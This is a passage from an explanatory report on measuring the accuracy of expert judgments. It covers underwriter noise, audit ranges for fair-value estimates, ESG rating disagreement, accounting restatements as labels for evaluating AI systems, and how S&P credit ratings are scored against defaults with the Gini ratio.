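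The median difference between pairs of underwriters was 55%, which is the gap between quotes of $9,500 and about $16,700. Among claims adjusters it was 43%. Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, reports that 48 underwriters took part in a 2015 study by Kahneman, apparently the same one. That sample is small for estimating the exact figure, but it should be large enough to distinguish a 55% gap from a 10% one.

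Kahneman and colleagues found much the same in their two organisations, where they averaged the differences over all pairs. An asset management firm tried a rougher version after hearing the insurer's results, by asking 42 of its investors for the fair value of one share.

| Group | What executives expected | Difference between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 10% or less | 55% (median) |
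| Claims adjusters | 10% or less | 43% (median) |
| Organisation A, about 70 professionals | 5% to 10% | 48% (average) |
| Organisation B, about 50 professionals | 5% to 10% | 60% (average) |
| 42 investors at one firm | No forecast given | 41% (median) |

The insurer and the two organisations are anonymous and may overlap, so the rows may not all be independent evidence. The investors had only a one-page description of the business, with three years of simplified accounts and two years of projections. Full accounts might have reduced their disagreement or increased it.

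Experience did not reduce the disagreement. Among professionals with at least five years in the job, the average difference was 46% in organisation A and 62% in organisation B, almost the same as for everyone. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters never learn whether they set the right premium, yet they grow more confident over the years because each new case reminds them of an old one and they decide it the same way. One underwriter at the insurer said she discussed three-quarters of her cases with her supervisor when she was new, but hardly needed to after a few years. She then had little chance to discover that a colleague would have charged a different premium.

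Such differences don't cancel out over thousands of policies. The company may lose the customers it overcharges, and it loses money on claims from those it undercharges. One senior executive put the yearly cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars. This can only be a rough guess, since nobody knew the right premium for any case.

Companies can reduce noise by averaging several experts' judgments. If four underwriters price a policy independently, the standard deviation of their average is half that of a single quote. Averaging doesn't reduce any bias they share, and the company pays for four assessments instead of one.

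Kahneman also told Frueh that algorithms are free of noise because the same problem always produces the same answer. That is true of a fixed formula, but language models often pick their words partly at random. Anyone auditing one therefore has to submit the same file several times, much as Ashton gave the auditors the same cases twice.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that investors who disagree make a market, and that rival companies benefit from trying different approaches. They object when a firm's answer depends on which employee happens to handle the case. Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, questions their more basic assumption that the world is full of bullseyes, like the target that teams shoot at in the book's opening. An insurance premium has something like a bullseye in the expected cost of the claims, even if nobody can see it. Under accounting rules, some estimates may have no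 single right figure.

### The auditor's acceptable range

Under the PCAOB's standard in the US, an auditor checks whether an estimate follows the accounting rules and is "reasonable in the circumstances". Auditors don't have to show that management picked the best number. To decide whether an estimate is reasonable, the auditor may work out an independent figure or a range. An older version of *ISA 540* defines this range as amounts derived from audit evidence and used to evaluate management's figure. If management's figure falls within the range, the auditor normally accepts it.

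The auditor starts with the range of possible outcomes and removes the unlikely ones at each end until every remaining value is reasonable. Under the older guidance, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces, the range should also ordinarily be no wider than performance materiality, an amount that auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they miss. According to the guidance, this isn't always possible, particularly in certain industries. When the range is wider, the company may still record the estimate, but the auditor may have to treat it as a significant risk and do more work.

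In *Extreme estimation uncertainty in fair value estimates*, Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined estimates that public companies had based on management's own models and inputs. They found that, in exceptional cases, reasonable changes in the inputs could move an estimate by many times the materiality threshold. Such changes often pass through the income statement, so reported profit can be just as uncertain.

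The valuation formula from the start of this report shows how this happens. Suppose a company earns 20 million before tax. The auditor sets materiality at 1 million, using the common rule of thumb of 5% of pre-tax profit. The company owns an asset that will pay 10 million next year, with payments growing by 2% a year after that. The auditor considers any discount rate from 7.5% to 8.5% reasonable.

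| Discount rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 10 / (0.075 − 0.02) | 181.8 million |
| 8.0% | 10 / (0.080 − 0.02) | 166.7 million |
| 8.5% | 10 / (0.085 − 0.02) | 153.8 million |

The range is 28 million wide, or 28 times materiality. If changes in the asset's value count towards profit, moving from the top of the range to the bottom would wipe out more than a year's earnings. To narrow the range to 1 million, the auditor would have to know the discount rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, and no expert claims such precision. The auditor can insist that the company correct a misstated invoice for 1.5 million but has no grounds to object to a valuation 13 million above the middle of the range.

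The range also influences how much correction an auditor asks for. Suppose management uses a discount rate of 7.4% and records 185.2 million, just outside the range. The asset is overstated by 17.4 million if measured from the midpoint of 167.8 million, but by only 3.4 million if measured from the nearest end of the range. Griffin (2014), in *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions*, found that auditors measure from the nearest end, which is consistent with a strict reading of the standards. A company with an aggressive valuation therefore only has to move to the most favourable figure the auditor will accept.

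Auditors have since had to accept wide ranges. The revised ISA 540, which took effect at the end of 2019, acknowledges that a range may be several times materiality, especially when the company's profit is small compared with its assets. The auditor must then make sure that evidence supports the whole range and that the company properly discloses the uncertainty. With such a range, the auditor can reject only extreme figures. If another auditor accepted rates from 7% to 8%, the company could justify a value of 200 million, so how closely auditors agree on the range itself also matters.

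### ESG ratings

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, and investors use them to choose shares and build funds. Good conduct never produces a result that everyone can see, as a loan or an insurance claim eventually does. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) argues that different raters' scores will keep diverging because they lack a single measurable outcome.

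*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI gave the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Correlations were lowest for governance, averaging 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could score below average with another rater.

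To find out why, Berg and colleagues separated three possible sources of disagreement: raters may consider different topics (scope), measure the same topic differently (measurement) or attach different importance to it (weight). The raters had 709 indicators between them, and each firm organised its own differently. The researchers sorted these into 64 categories, one for each attribute for which at least two raters had an indicator. The water category, for instance, contains eleven indicators, including Refinitiv's measure of water recycling and Sustainalytics' measure of water intensity. Indicators that only one rater used stayed separate.

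They then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score, and used regression to estimate how much weight the rater gave each category. With these weights, the category scores explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the published ratings. They could then use the scores and weights to break down the difference between any two ratings.

An invented company shows the arithmetic. The scores are in standard deviations from the average company.

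| Category | Rater A: score × weight | Rater B: score × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 | −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20 |
| Water | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Lobbying | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 | Not covered |
| Taxes | Not covered | −1.0 × 0.3 = −0.30 |
| Overall rating | 0.95 | −0.35 |

The ratings differ by 1.30. Lobbying adds 0.30 to A's rating and taxes take 0.30 off B's, so scope accounts for 0.60. Giving both raters the same weights on the categories they share, say 0.45 for labour practices and 0.30 for water, isolates measurement. Their scores differ by 1.5 on labour practices and are the same on water, so measurement accounts for 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675. The remaining 0.025 comes from the difference in their actual weights.

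Berg and colleagues estimated the common weights by regression and repeated the calculation for all 924 companies and every pair of raters. On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. These shares varied a good deal between pairs. Scope explained 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data, while measurement explained 79% of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv.

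Measurement disagreement here includes differences in the choice of indicator as well as errors. One rater may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits, and both may have counted correctly. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, they would have found none that the raters shared, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. In an alternative analysis based on regression, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight still accounted for a small share, so investors who only reweight the categories to their own taste will not remove much of the disagreement.

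Some of the disagreement looks like error. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is public record, but the raters' scores on it correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG were negatively correlated, so when one rated a company well, the other tended to rate it badly.

A rater's overall impression of a company also seems to affect its scores in individual categories. Berg and colleagues found that, after allowing for the company and the category, the rater's identity explained another 15% of the variation in category scores. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in others. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so an analyst who admires a company's safety record may be generous about its human rights policy. A rater's 50 category scores then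 contain less independent evidence than 50 separate judgments would.

### Disclosure and disagreement

If raters disagree because they lack information, companies could reduce the disagreement by publishing more. Better financial disclosure goes with analysts' earnings forecasts that are closer to each other and with fewer split credit ratings, where agencies give the same borrower different grades. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, tested the idea on ESG ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics, using 30,700 yearly observations of 5,637 companies from 2004 to 2016.

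They found the opposite. Companies that disclosed more about their conduct received ratings that differed more, and the same company's ratings tended to move further apart as it disclosed more. Companies choose how much to disclose, so the link might have had some other cause. To test this, the researchers looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After a new rule, disagreement about the affected companies rose compared with disagreement about companies elsewhere. This is stronger evidence that disclosure itself increased disagreement, although other reforms introduced at the same time could have contributed.

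Their explanation is that raters treat missing information in similar ways. When a company doesn't report on an issue that matters in its industry, raters tend to assume the worst, and on minor issues they tend to fill in the industry average. But once a company publishes its workplace injury rate, each rater has to decide whether that rate is good or bad. The effect came mainly from environmental and social matters. Governance has had codes and textbooks for decades, and raters have more settled ideas about good practice there than they do for the environment. In the version published in 2022, the researchers add that raters disagree more about outcomes, such as injuries, than about policies.

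If this explanation is right, some of the raters' agreement about secretive companies came only from a shared rule of thumb for missing data. A study that graded raters by agreement would then have scored them highest on the companies they knew least about.

Regulators could also produce agreement by requiring every rater to use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure, allow companies to manipulate it and remove the incentive to develop a better one. They also find that existing ratings contain some information about share returns, even though the raters disagree. But a high return doesn't show that a company treated its workers well, so returns can't settle which rater was right.

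## Restated accounts as evidence of bad judgment

Someone has the authority to decide whether published accounts are right, but nobody can do the same for ESG ratings, so raters can disagree for years. A company that finds a material error in its past accounts must correct them, and investors can see the correction. Researchers have used these restatements to grade managers, auditors and, more recently, audit firms' investment in AI. A restatement is good evidence that the original figure was wrong, but many wrong figures are never restated.

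### Errors and changes in estimate

US accounting rules, set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), define an error in a part called ASC 250. The definition comes from FASB's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005) and covers arithmetical mistakes, mistakes in applying the accounting rules, and "oversight or misuse of facts that existed" when the company prepared the accounts. It distinguishes an error from a change in estimate in nearly the same way as the international standard, IAS 8, but has no test of whether the company could reasonably have obtained the information.

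Suppose a bank's 2024 accounts included an allowance of 40 million for bad loans, and the bank eventually lost 70 million on them.

| Why the allowance was too low | Treatment | Where the extra 30 million appears |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet left out one branch's loans | Error | Restated 2024 accounts |
| Staff recorded missed payments, but nobody used the records | Error | Restated 2024 accounts |
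| A large local employer closed without warning in mid-2025 | Change in estimate | 2025 profit |
| Managers chose the most hopeful forecast the auditor would accept | Usually a change in estimate | 2025 profit |

The managers in the last row slanted their estimate, but the result appears in the accounts in the same way as the bad luck in the row above, so a study that counts restatements would not count it as bad judgment.

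Companies also can't use hindsight when they correct an error. In the IASB's example, a company that miscalculated what it owed for employees' sick leave must ignore, when it corrects the figure, a severe flu season that came after it published the accounts. Some commenters on a draft of the standard objected that restating old accounts was itself an unjustifiable use of hindsight. In a text reproduced by the Australian standard-setter, the AASB, the board replied that it was not, because an error is by definition a failure to use information that was available at the time.

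For some estimates, nobody can separate what was knowable when the estimate was made from what people learned later. IAS 8 gives the example of fair values that rely heavily on unobservable inputs, such as the discount rate for an asset that never trades. When the two can't be separated, the standard does not require the company to restate the old figure. The figures that depend most on judgment are therefore among the hardest to restate.

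Many restatements concern something other than bad judgment. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 a year earlier, using the Audit Analytics database that most researchers in this field rely on. The most common problem, in 27% of them, was the treatment of debt and equity, followed by revenue recognition at 14%. Whether a security counts as debt or equity depends largely on which rule applies, so an AI system could be good at catching such errors and still be poor at judging a loan allowance.

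### Reissues and revisions

A US company can restate its accounts in two ways. If the error was material to the old accounts, the company must reissue them and file a notice that investors should no longer rely on the originals. This is called a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial to the old accounts but would distort the current ones, the company can revise the old figures where they appear for comparison in its next report. Investors can easily overlook this kind, called a "little r" restatement.

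Suppose a company's inventory overstatement grows by 1 million a year for three years, while errors under 3.5 million are immaterial. In the fourth year, profits fall and the materiality threshold drops to 2 million. Taking the accumulated 3 million out of that year's profit would distort it, so the company revises the three earlier years instead.

Revisions rose from about 35% of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, according to figures that the acting chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cited in a staff statement (Munter, 2022, *Assessing Materiality*). The total number of restatements fell every year from 2013 to 2020. Companies may have made fewer serious errors, or become more willing to call a serious error immaterial.

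Munter gives reasons to suspect that bias explains some decisions that an error is immaterial. SEC staff had seen analyses that seemed biased towards that conclusion. Some companies argued that investors ignored the part of the accounts that was wrong, and others argued that many companies had made the same mistake. The staff found neither argument persuasive. Reissuing accounts can lead to lawsuits, a lower share price and the recovery of executives' bonuses, so the people deciding whether an error is material may lose money if they decide that it is.

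The National Law Review explains that the SEC's newer rule on recovering executive pay applies to both kinds of restatement, revisions and reissues. This weakens one reason for preferring a revision. Managers still have a reason to describe an error as a change in estimate, because the rule doesn't cover such changes.

### Grading auditors by restatements

An auditor who approves accounts that later need a Big R restatement gave the wrong opinion. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that audit quality means the accuracy of the auditor's opinion, and that training, procedures and independence matter because they help to achieve it. They cite research in which restatements were among the best predictors of the faults inspectors find in audits, and the best predictor of SEC enforcement cases.

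To see whether the people who hire auditors agree, the researchers asked 17 members of company audit committees to make 12 choices each between pairs of imaginary audit teams. The teams differed in the accuracy of their last ten opinions, their inspection record, their procedures, their quality controls, the lead partner's experience and how well they communicated. Accuracy influenced the choices most, but its lead over communication was not statistically significant. When one team was more accurate and the other was better at everything else, only 5 of the 17 chose the more accurate team.

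The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it partly through personal contacts. Audit committees also help to choose the auditors they are judging, so it is not surprising that 19 of the 20 members whom Doxey and colleagues interviewed thought audit quality was high. The researchers also describe a 2016 survey in which investors put more weight on the audit team's competence, its planning for major risks and its independence. The international forum of audit regulators rejects the measure for its own work. It holds that management is responsible for the accuracy of the accounts, and that an audit should be judged on whether the auditor did the work needed to detect an error.

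The regulators' objection is easiest to see with an auditor who does no work. Suppose 10% of companies' draft accounts contain a material error, and 30% of the errors left after the audit are eventually discovered. The idle auditor faces a 3% chance of a restatement for each client. With 20 clients, the chance of no restatements is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Doxey and colleagues reply, correctly, that such an auditor's record would deteriorate over time, but this could take many audits. Restatements work better for grading the whole market, or a large firm, than for grading one partner.

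Across the whole market, they report that about 8.5% of US companies' 2005 accounts later needed a Big R restatement. The rate fell below 5% by 2007 and has recently been between 1% and 2%. They compare these rates with 5%, a common rule of thumb for the acceptable risk of a wrong audit opinion.

### Inspection findings

PCAOB inspectors grade the audit work directly by reviewing parts of the files from audits they select. The most serious published result, a Part I.A finding, means the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it.

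Inspection findings make the audit profession look much worse than restatements do. Doxey and colleagues' paper gives figures for 2004 to 2021, when inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits but uncovered 233 restatements, about one for every 19 deficient audits. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, reports one restatement from 312 inspected audits for 2025 in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The pattern is similar outside the United States. An international survey of regulators for 2025, reported by Thomson Reuters, recorded findings in 292 of 836 audits, with a warning that these did not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

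An auditor can collect too little evidence about a figure that happens to be right, so the audits may have had serious faults even though few accounts were restated. The low number of restatements is also weak evidence that the accounts were right, because the inspectors checked the auditors' work and did not re-audit the companies.

PCAOB inspectors reviewed 780 audits in 2025 and made Part I.A findings in 23% of them, down from 38% in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Flook (2026) gives rates of 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG, compared with 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

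The drop at the four largest firms is too big to be chance, but the inspectors may have changed as well as the auditors. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. By the time the reports came out, the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, so outsiders don't know whether the board removed any. The post describes its suspicion as speculative. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman said the regulator was still working out what had caused the results.

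Anyone who used Part I.A findings to train or test an AI system would run into this problem. If the inspectors became more lenient in 2025, a system trained on earlier findings would appear to raise more false alarms, even if it judged the audits as well as before.

### AI investment and later restatements

Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022) used restatements to test whether AI improves audits. They examined more than 310,000 employee profiles from the 36 largest US audit firms for 2010 to 2019, and counted employees as AI workers if their jobs, patents, publications or awards involved techniques such as machine learning. These workers made up just 0.08% of staff in 2010 and 0.39% in 2018.

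The researchers then tested whether clients of firms that had hired more AI workers over the previous three years were less likely to restate their accounts. They controlled for the year and for the client's industry, size, growth, debts and other characteristics. The main analysis stopped with the 2017 accounts to leave up to three years for errors to surface. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring, which is about seven more AI workers for every 10,000 staff.

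| Outcome | Share of clients affected | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 14% | 5.0% |
| Material restatement | 3% | 1.4% |
| Restatement with SEC involvement | 1% | 0.3% |

The paper's equation predicts the probability of a restatement directly, so the reductions are most naturally read as percentage points. On that reading, an increase in AI hiring of seven people in 10,000 went with about a third fewer restatements and nearly half as many material ones, which are very large effects for such a small increase.

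Several other results fit the idea that AI was responsible. AI workers at the client and hires with general data skills made almost no difference. The effect was larger in 2014 to 2017 than in 2010 to 2013, when audit firms had fewer AI tools, and larger for older clients, which have more data to analyse. In interviews, audit partners said that central teams built the tools for the whole firm, and firm-wide AI hiring did predict restatements much better than hiring at the local office.

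But audit firms did not hire AI workers at random. A firm that was investing in AI may also have been improving its training or dropping its riskiest clients, and the controls can't capture every such change. The effective sample is also smaller than the number of clients, because AI hiring varied only between 36 audit firms and all of a firm's clients in a given year share one value. The researchers adjusted their standard errors for repeated observations of the same client but not for clients with the same auditor, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

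A third explanation is that restatements count only the errors someone discovers. The auditor who approved last year's accounts is often the one who would discover the error this year. If its software misses a certain kind of error in 2015, it will probably miss it again in 2016, and the client won't restate. Fewer restatements could therefore mean fewer errors or fewer discoveries. The software was also the machine learning of the 2010s, which mostly searched for unusual transactions, so the results are weak evidence about language models that draft or challenge an estimate.

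### Models trained on enforcement cases

In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (2020), Bao, Ke and colleagues trained a model to find fraudulent accounts, using SEC enforcement cases as examples of fraud. The model combined many decision trees and used raw figures from the annual accounts, such as inventory and receivables. Earlier models had mostly used financial ratios, and the researchers reported that theirs was better at ranking fraudulent accounts as more suspicious than honest ones.

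Fraud takes time to discover, so most of the frauds in accounts that are only a year old are still labelled "honest", and a model trained on those accounts would learn from the wrong labels. Bao and colleagues therefore left a gap of about two years between the accounts they trained on and the accounts they tested on. They also ended the main test in 2008, because the SEC brought fewer accounting cases after the financial crisis.

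Frauds that last several years cause another difficulty. If a company inflated its revenue from 1999 to 2004, a model trained on its 1999 accounts could identify the 2004 accounts by recognising the company, without having learned anything about fraud in general. Bao and colleagues therefore relabelled the training years of such frauds as honest. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning in the Detection of Accounting Fraud*, objected that Bao and colleagues had split some long frauds into separate cases, which escaped the relabelling, and that the reported advantage depended on this. The team defended its coding in a reply, and the journal published an erratum in 2022.

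The dispute depended on a small number of cases because enforcement is rare. When a test year contains only a few dozen known frauds, relabelling a handful can change which model performs best. The dispute could not settle how many of the "honest" companies in the data had committed fraud that the SEC never pursued.

### Misconduct that nobody detects

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) estimated that number using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, regulators and others examined their accounts closely. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others before the collapse, any extra fraud found among them must be due to the extra scrutiny.

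Suppose investigators found fraud at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of similar companies. Ordinary scrutiny then catches one fraud in three if the scrutiny of Andersen's clients caught them all, and fewer if it missed some. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Doxey and colleagues report that Dyck and colleagues put the share of companies committing securities fraud before the 2002 reforms at 10%, and the share with materially misstated accounts at 41%. The estimates depend on Andersen's clients having been typical and may not apply to later years.

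Other methods give a wide range of estimates. Doxey and colleagues describe a model by Zakolyukina (2018) that implies between 2% and 22% of chief executives misstate earnings each year, though mostly by small amounts. They also describe a survey by Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in which no executive admitted, when asked directly, to fraud in their company's accounts over the past five years. The survey also asked indirectly, by having executives say only how many statements on a list were true. Some lists included the statement about fraud, and the difference in average count between lists with and without it gives the share of executives it applies to, without identifying any of them. This produced an estimate of 12.4%, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2% to 23.6%.

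Doxey and colleagues doubt that undetected misstatement is widespread. Auditors, short-sellers, whistleblowers and regulators all have reasons to look for it, and they rarely find it even where they suspect it. In one study they cite, the SEC sent comment letters about 6,702 sets of annual accounts, and only 211 restatements seemed to follow. Doxey and colleagues add that doubling the restatement rate would still leave it below 5% in most years.

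Whether doubling is enough depends on what share of errors are found. Big R restatements averaged about 3.1% over the whole period studied. The true rate of material misstatement would be below 5% only if companies eventually corrected at least 62% of misstatements. If they corrected 30%, it would be about 10%. The one-third estimate concerns fraud, which people work to conceal, so honest mistakes may be found more often.

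### Grading an AI against incomplete labels

Suppose an AI system flags 100 company filings as wrong, and 90 of them are. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90%. But companies restate only 30% of wrong filings, so a researcher who checks the flags against restatements confirms only 0.30 × 90 = 27 of them and reports a precision of 27%. The researcher counts the other 73 as false alarms, although 63 of them are wrong filings that the companies never restated.

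If every wrong filing has the same 30% chance of being restated, the undercount does little harm. Dividing the observed 27% by 0.30 gives the true 90%. A comparison between two AI systems is also right on average, because both lose the same proportion of their correct flags. Recall, the share of all wrong filings that the system flags, doesn't change either. If there are 500 wrong filings, the true recall is 90/500 = 18%. Companies restate 150 of the 500, including 27 that the system flagged, so recall measured from restatements is 27/150, which is also 18%.

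But the chance of detection varies. From 2005 to 2024, 29% of companies with Big R restatements had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies generally, according to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), which implies that companies with a new auditor were roughly three times as likely to announce a restatement. New auditors may be finding errors that the old ones missed, or companies with bad accounts may lose their auditors more often. In either case, a model trained on restatements would learn to treat a change of auditor as a warning sign, although under the first explanation the change predicts the discovery of errors rather than their presence.

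Regulators alone can also produce many restatement labels at once. In 2021 the SEC disagreed with how special purpose acquisition companies (shell companies that raise money to buy a business) commonly classified some of their securities. Ideagen counts more than 1,000 restatements connected with these companies that year, and 13 in 2025. A system tested on the 2021 data could score well just by flagging shell companies.

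The worse of two systems can score higher if some errors are more likely to be detected than others. For example, system A might mostly flag large companies with new auditors, where most errors come to light, while system B mostly flags obscure valuations at small companies, where fewer do.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Actually wrong | 50 | 90 |
| Share of wrong filings later restated | 60% | 20% |
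| Restatements among the flags | 30 | 18 |
| Measured precision | 30% | 18% |
| True precision | 50% | 90% |

Dividing both scores by the average detection rate of 30% doesn't help. It gives A a perfect 100% and B only 60%.

The system can also influence its own score once people act on its flags. The first system flagged 90 of the 500 wrong filings. Suppose a regulator investigates every flag and gets companies to restate 81 of those 90, while companies restate only 30% of the other 410, or 123. The measured recall is then 81/(81 + 123), or 40%, although the system still finds only 18% of the errors. If the next version trains on these restatements, it will learn to flag the same kinds of filings as the first version.

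A researcher could avoid much of this problem by having independent accountants re-examine a random sample of filings without telling them which ones the system had flagged. In the original example, checking 20 of the 73 apparent false alarms should find about 17 real errors. This works for a missing branch or a misapplied rule, but to judge an optimistic loan forecast, the accountants would first have to agree on what counts as wrong.

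## Corporate credit ratings tested against defaults

Defaults are easier to detect than errors in old accounts because lenders notice at once when a borrower stops paying. Rating agencies count defaults every year, so anyone can take the ratings an agency published on a given day and check which of the rated companies later defaulted.

*Corporate Bond Quality and Investor Experience* (Hickman, 1958), an early study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compared ratings with defaults for American corporate bonds issued between 1900 and 1943. About 6% of the bonds in the top grade, by value, later defaulted, compared with about 42% of those below the fourth grade. The agencies were much less successful at separating excellent bonds from good ones, since the top two grades had almost the same default rate. The lowest group still earned the highest average return, because investors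 had paid less for those bonds.

### What the letters claim

Because ratings are relative, S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines an AAA obligation only in words, as one where the borrower's capacity to pay is "extremely strong". The share of companies that default at each grade varies widely from year to year, as the default study for 2024 by S&P Global Ratings makes clear:

| Rating on 1 January | Average share defaulting within the year, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year |
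|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

In 2009, after the financial crisis, 10.9% of B-rated companies defaulted, almost exactly the rate for the much weaker CCC/C group in 2021, when credit was cheap. In both years, CCC/C companies defaulted far more often than B-rated ones, so the ranking held although the level of risk had changed. A bank that needs a default probability for its loan allowance therefore has to combine the rating with its own forecast of the economy.

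The test also has to use ratings of companies rather than of individual bonds. A bond's rating may reflect how much investors would recover after a default, so a company's junior bonds usually get a lower grade than its senior ones even though both may default on the same day. S&P's default study avoids this problem by counting each company once.

### The Gini ratio

The usual way to score a ranking is to compare companies in pairs. Suppose an agency ranks ten companies from riskiest to safest, and the first and fourth default. Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. The agency ordered a pair correctly if it ranked the defaulter as riskier.

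The company in place 1 is correctly ordered against all eight survivors. The company in place 4 is correctly ordered against the six below it on the list, but the agency wrongly thought the survivors in places 2 and 3 were riskier. That makes 14 correct pairs out of 16, or 87.5%. Random ranking would get half the pairs right on average, so the Gini ratio rescales the result to make random order 0 and perfect order 1:

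Gini ratio = 2 × share of pairs in the correct order − 1 = 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75

If two companies have the same grade, the pair counts as half correct.

S&P gets the same number from a graph. Starting with the lowest-rated companies and moving up the scale, it plots the cumulative share of defaulters against the cumulative share of all companies. Random ratings would produce a diagonal line, while good ratings produce a curve that rises steeply at first. The Gini ratio is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area that a perfect ranking would give. In the example, these areas are 0.3 and 0.4, so the ratio is again 0.75.

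When there are few defaults, a single one can change the ratio a lot. If the second default had come from place 8 instead of place 4, only 10 of the 16 pairs would be in the correct order, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

### How S&P's ratings score

S&P Global Ratings reports a one-year Gini ratio of 89.4% for 2024, down from 90.2% in 2023. The average since 1981, weighted by the number of companies each year, is 82.9%. The yearly figures have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the 0.8-point fall in 2024 is within the usual yearly variation.

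The study's default counts and rates are detailed enough to recalculate most of that score. The company counts below are approximate because they come from dividing defaults by rounded default rates.

| Rating on 1 January 2024 | Companies | Defaulted during 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CCC/C | 342 | 97 |
| B | 1,743 | 30 |
| BB | 1,189 | 2 |
| BBB or higher | 3,541 | 1 |

These four groups contain 130 defaulters and 6,685 survivors, which make 869,050 pairs. About 93.7% of the pairs are in the correct order, giving a Gini ratio of 0.87. S&P's own figure is probably a little higher because it also uses the finer grades within each group, such as B+ and B−.

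Most of this score comes from separating the companies rated CCC/C from the rest. That group included 74.6% of the defaulters but only 3.7% of the survivors. An agency that gave these companies one grade and all others a higher one would have scored 0.746 − 0.037, or 0.71. Among the companies rated B or higher, the ratio is 0.67, based on just 33 defaults.

Companies in the CCC/C group are often already in visible trouble. S&P defines a CCC obligation as currently vulnerable to nonpayment. Among companies that have defaulted since 1981, the median rating was B+ seven years before default, B− nine months before and CCC about a month before. Scoring only the last rating before default would therefore make any agency look excellent. S&P instead uses the ratings as of 1 January, but if a company defaults in February, most of its decline has already happened by then.

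Longer horizons are harder:

| Time after the rating | All companies | Financial | Nonfinancial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 82.9% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Three years | 75.1% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Five years | 71.7% | 63.9% | 68.5% |
| Seven years | 69.2% | 59.7% | 66.0% |

According to S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025), the decline is expected because companies that start with high ratings have more time to deteriorate. The last row matters more than the first to an investor who plans to hold a seven-year bond to maturity.

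In every row, the combined score is higher than the score for either sector. Mixing the sectors adds pairs that are easy to rank, such as a highly rated insurer that survives and a weak retailer that fails. Two Gini ratios are therefore comparable only if they are calculated for similar groups of companies. The ratio also differs by region. S&P Global Ratings reports 86.2% for US companies in 2024, three points below the global figure.

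S&P published its study of 2025 on 18 March 2026. Defaults fell by 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*. That implies about 117 defaults, down from 145 in 2024. By mid-November 2026 the count was 92, down from 102 a year earlier, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Credit Research & Insights* (2026). With fewer defaults, there are fewer cases for testing the ratings.

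### Companies that leave and companies that return

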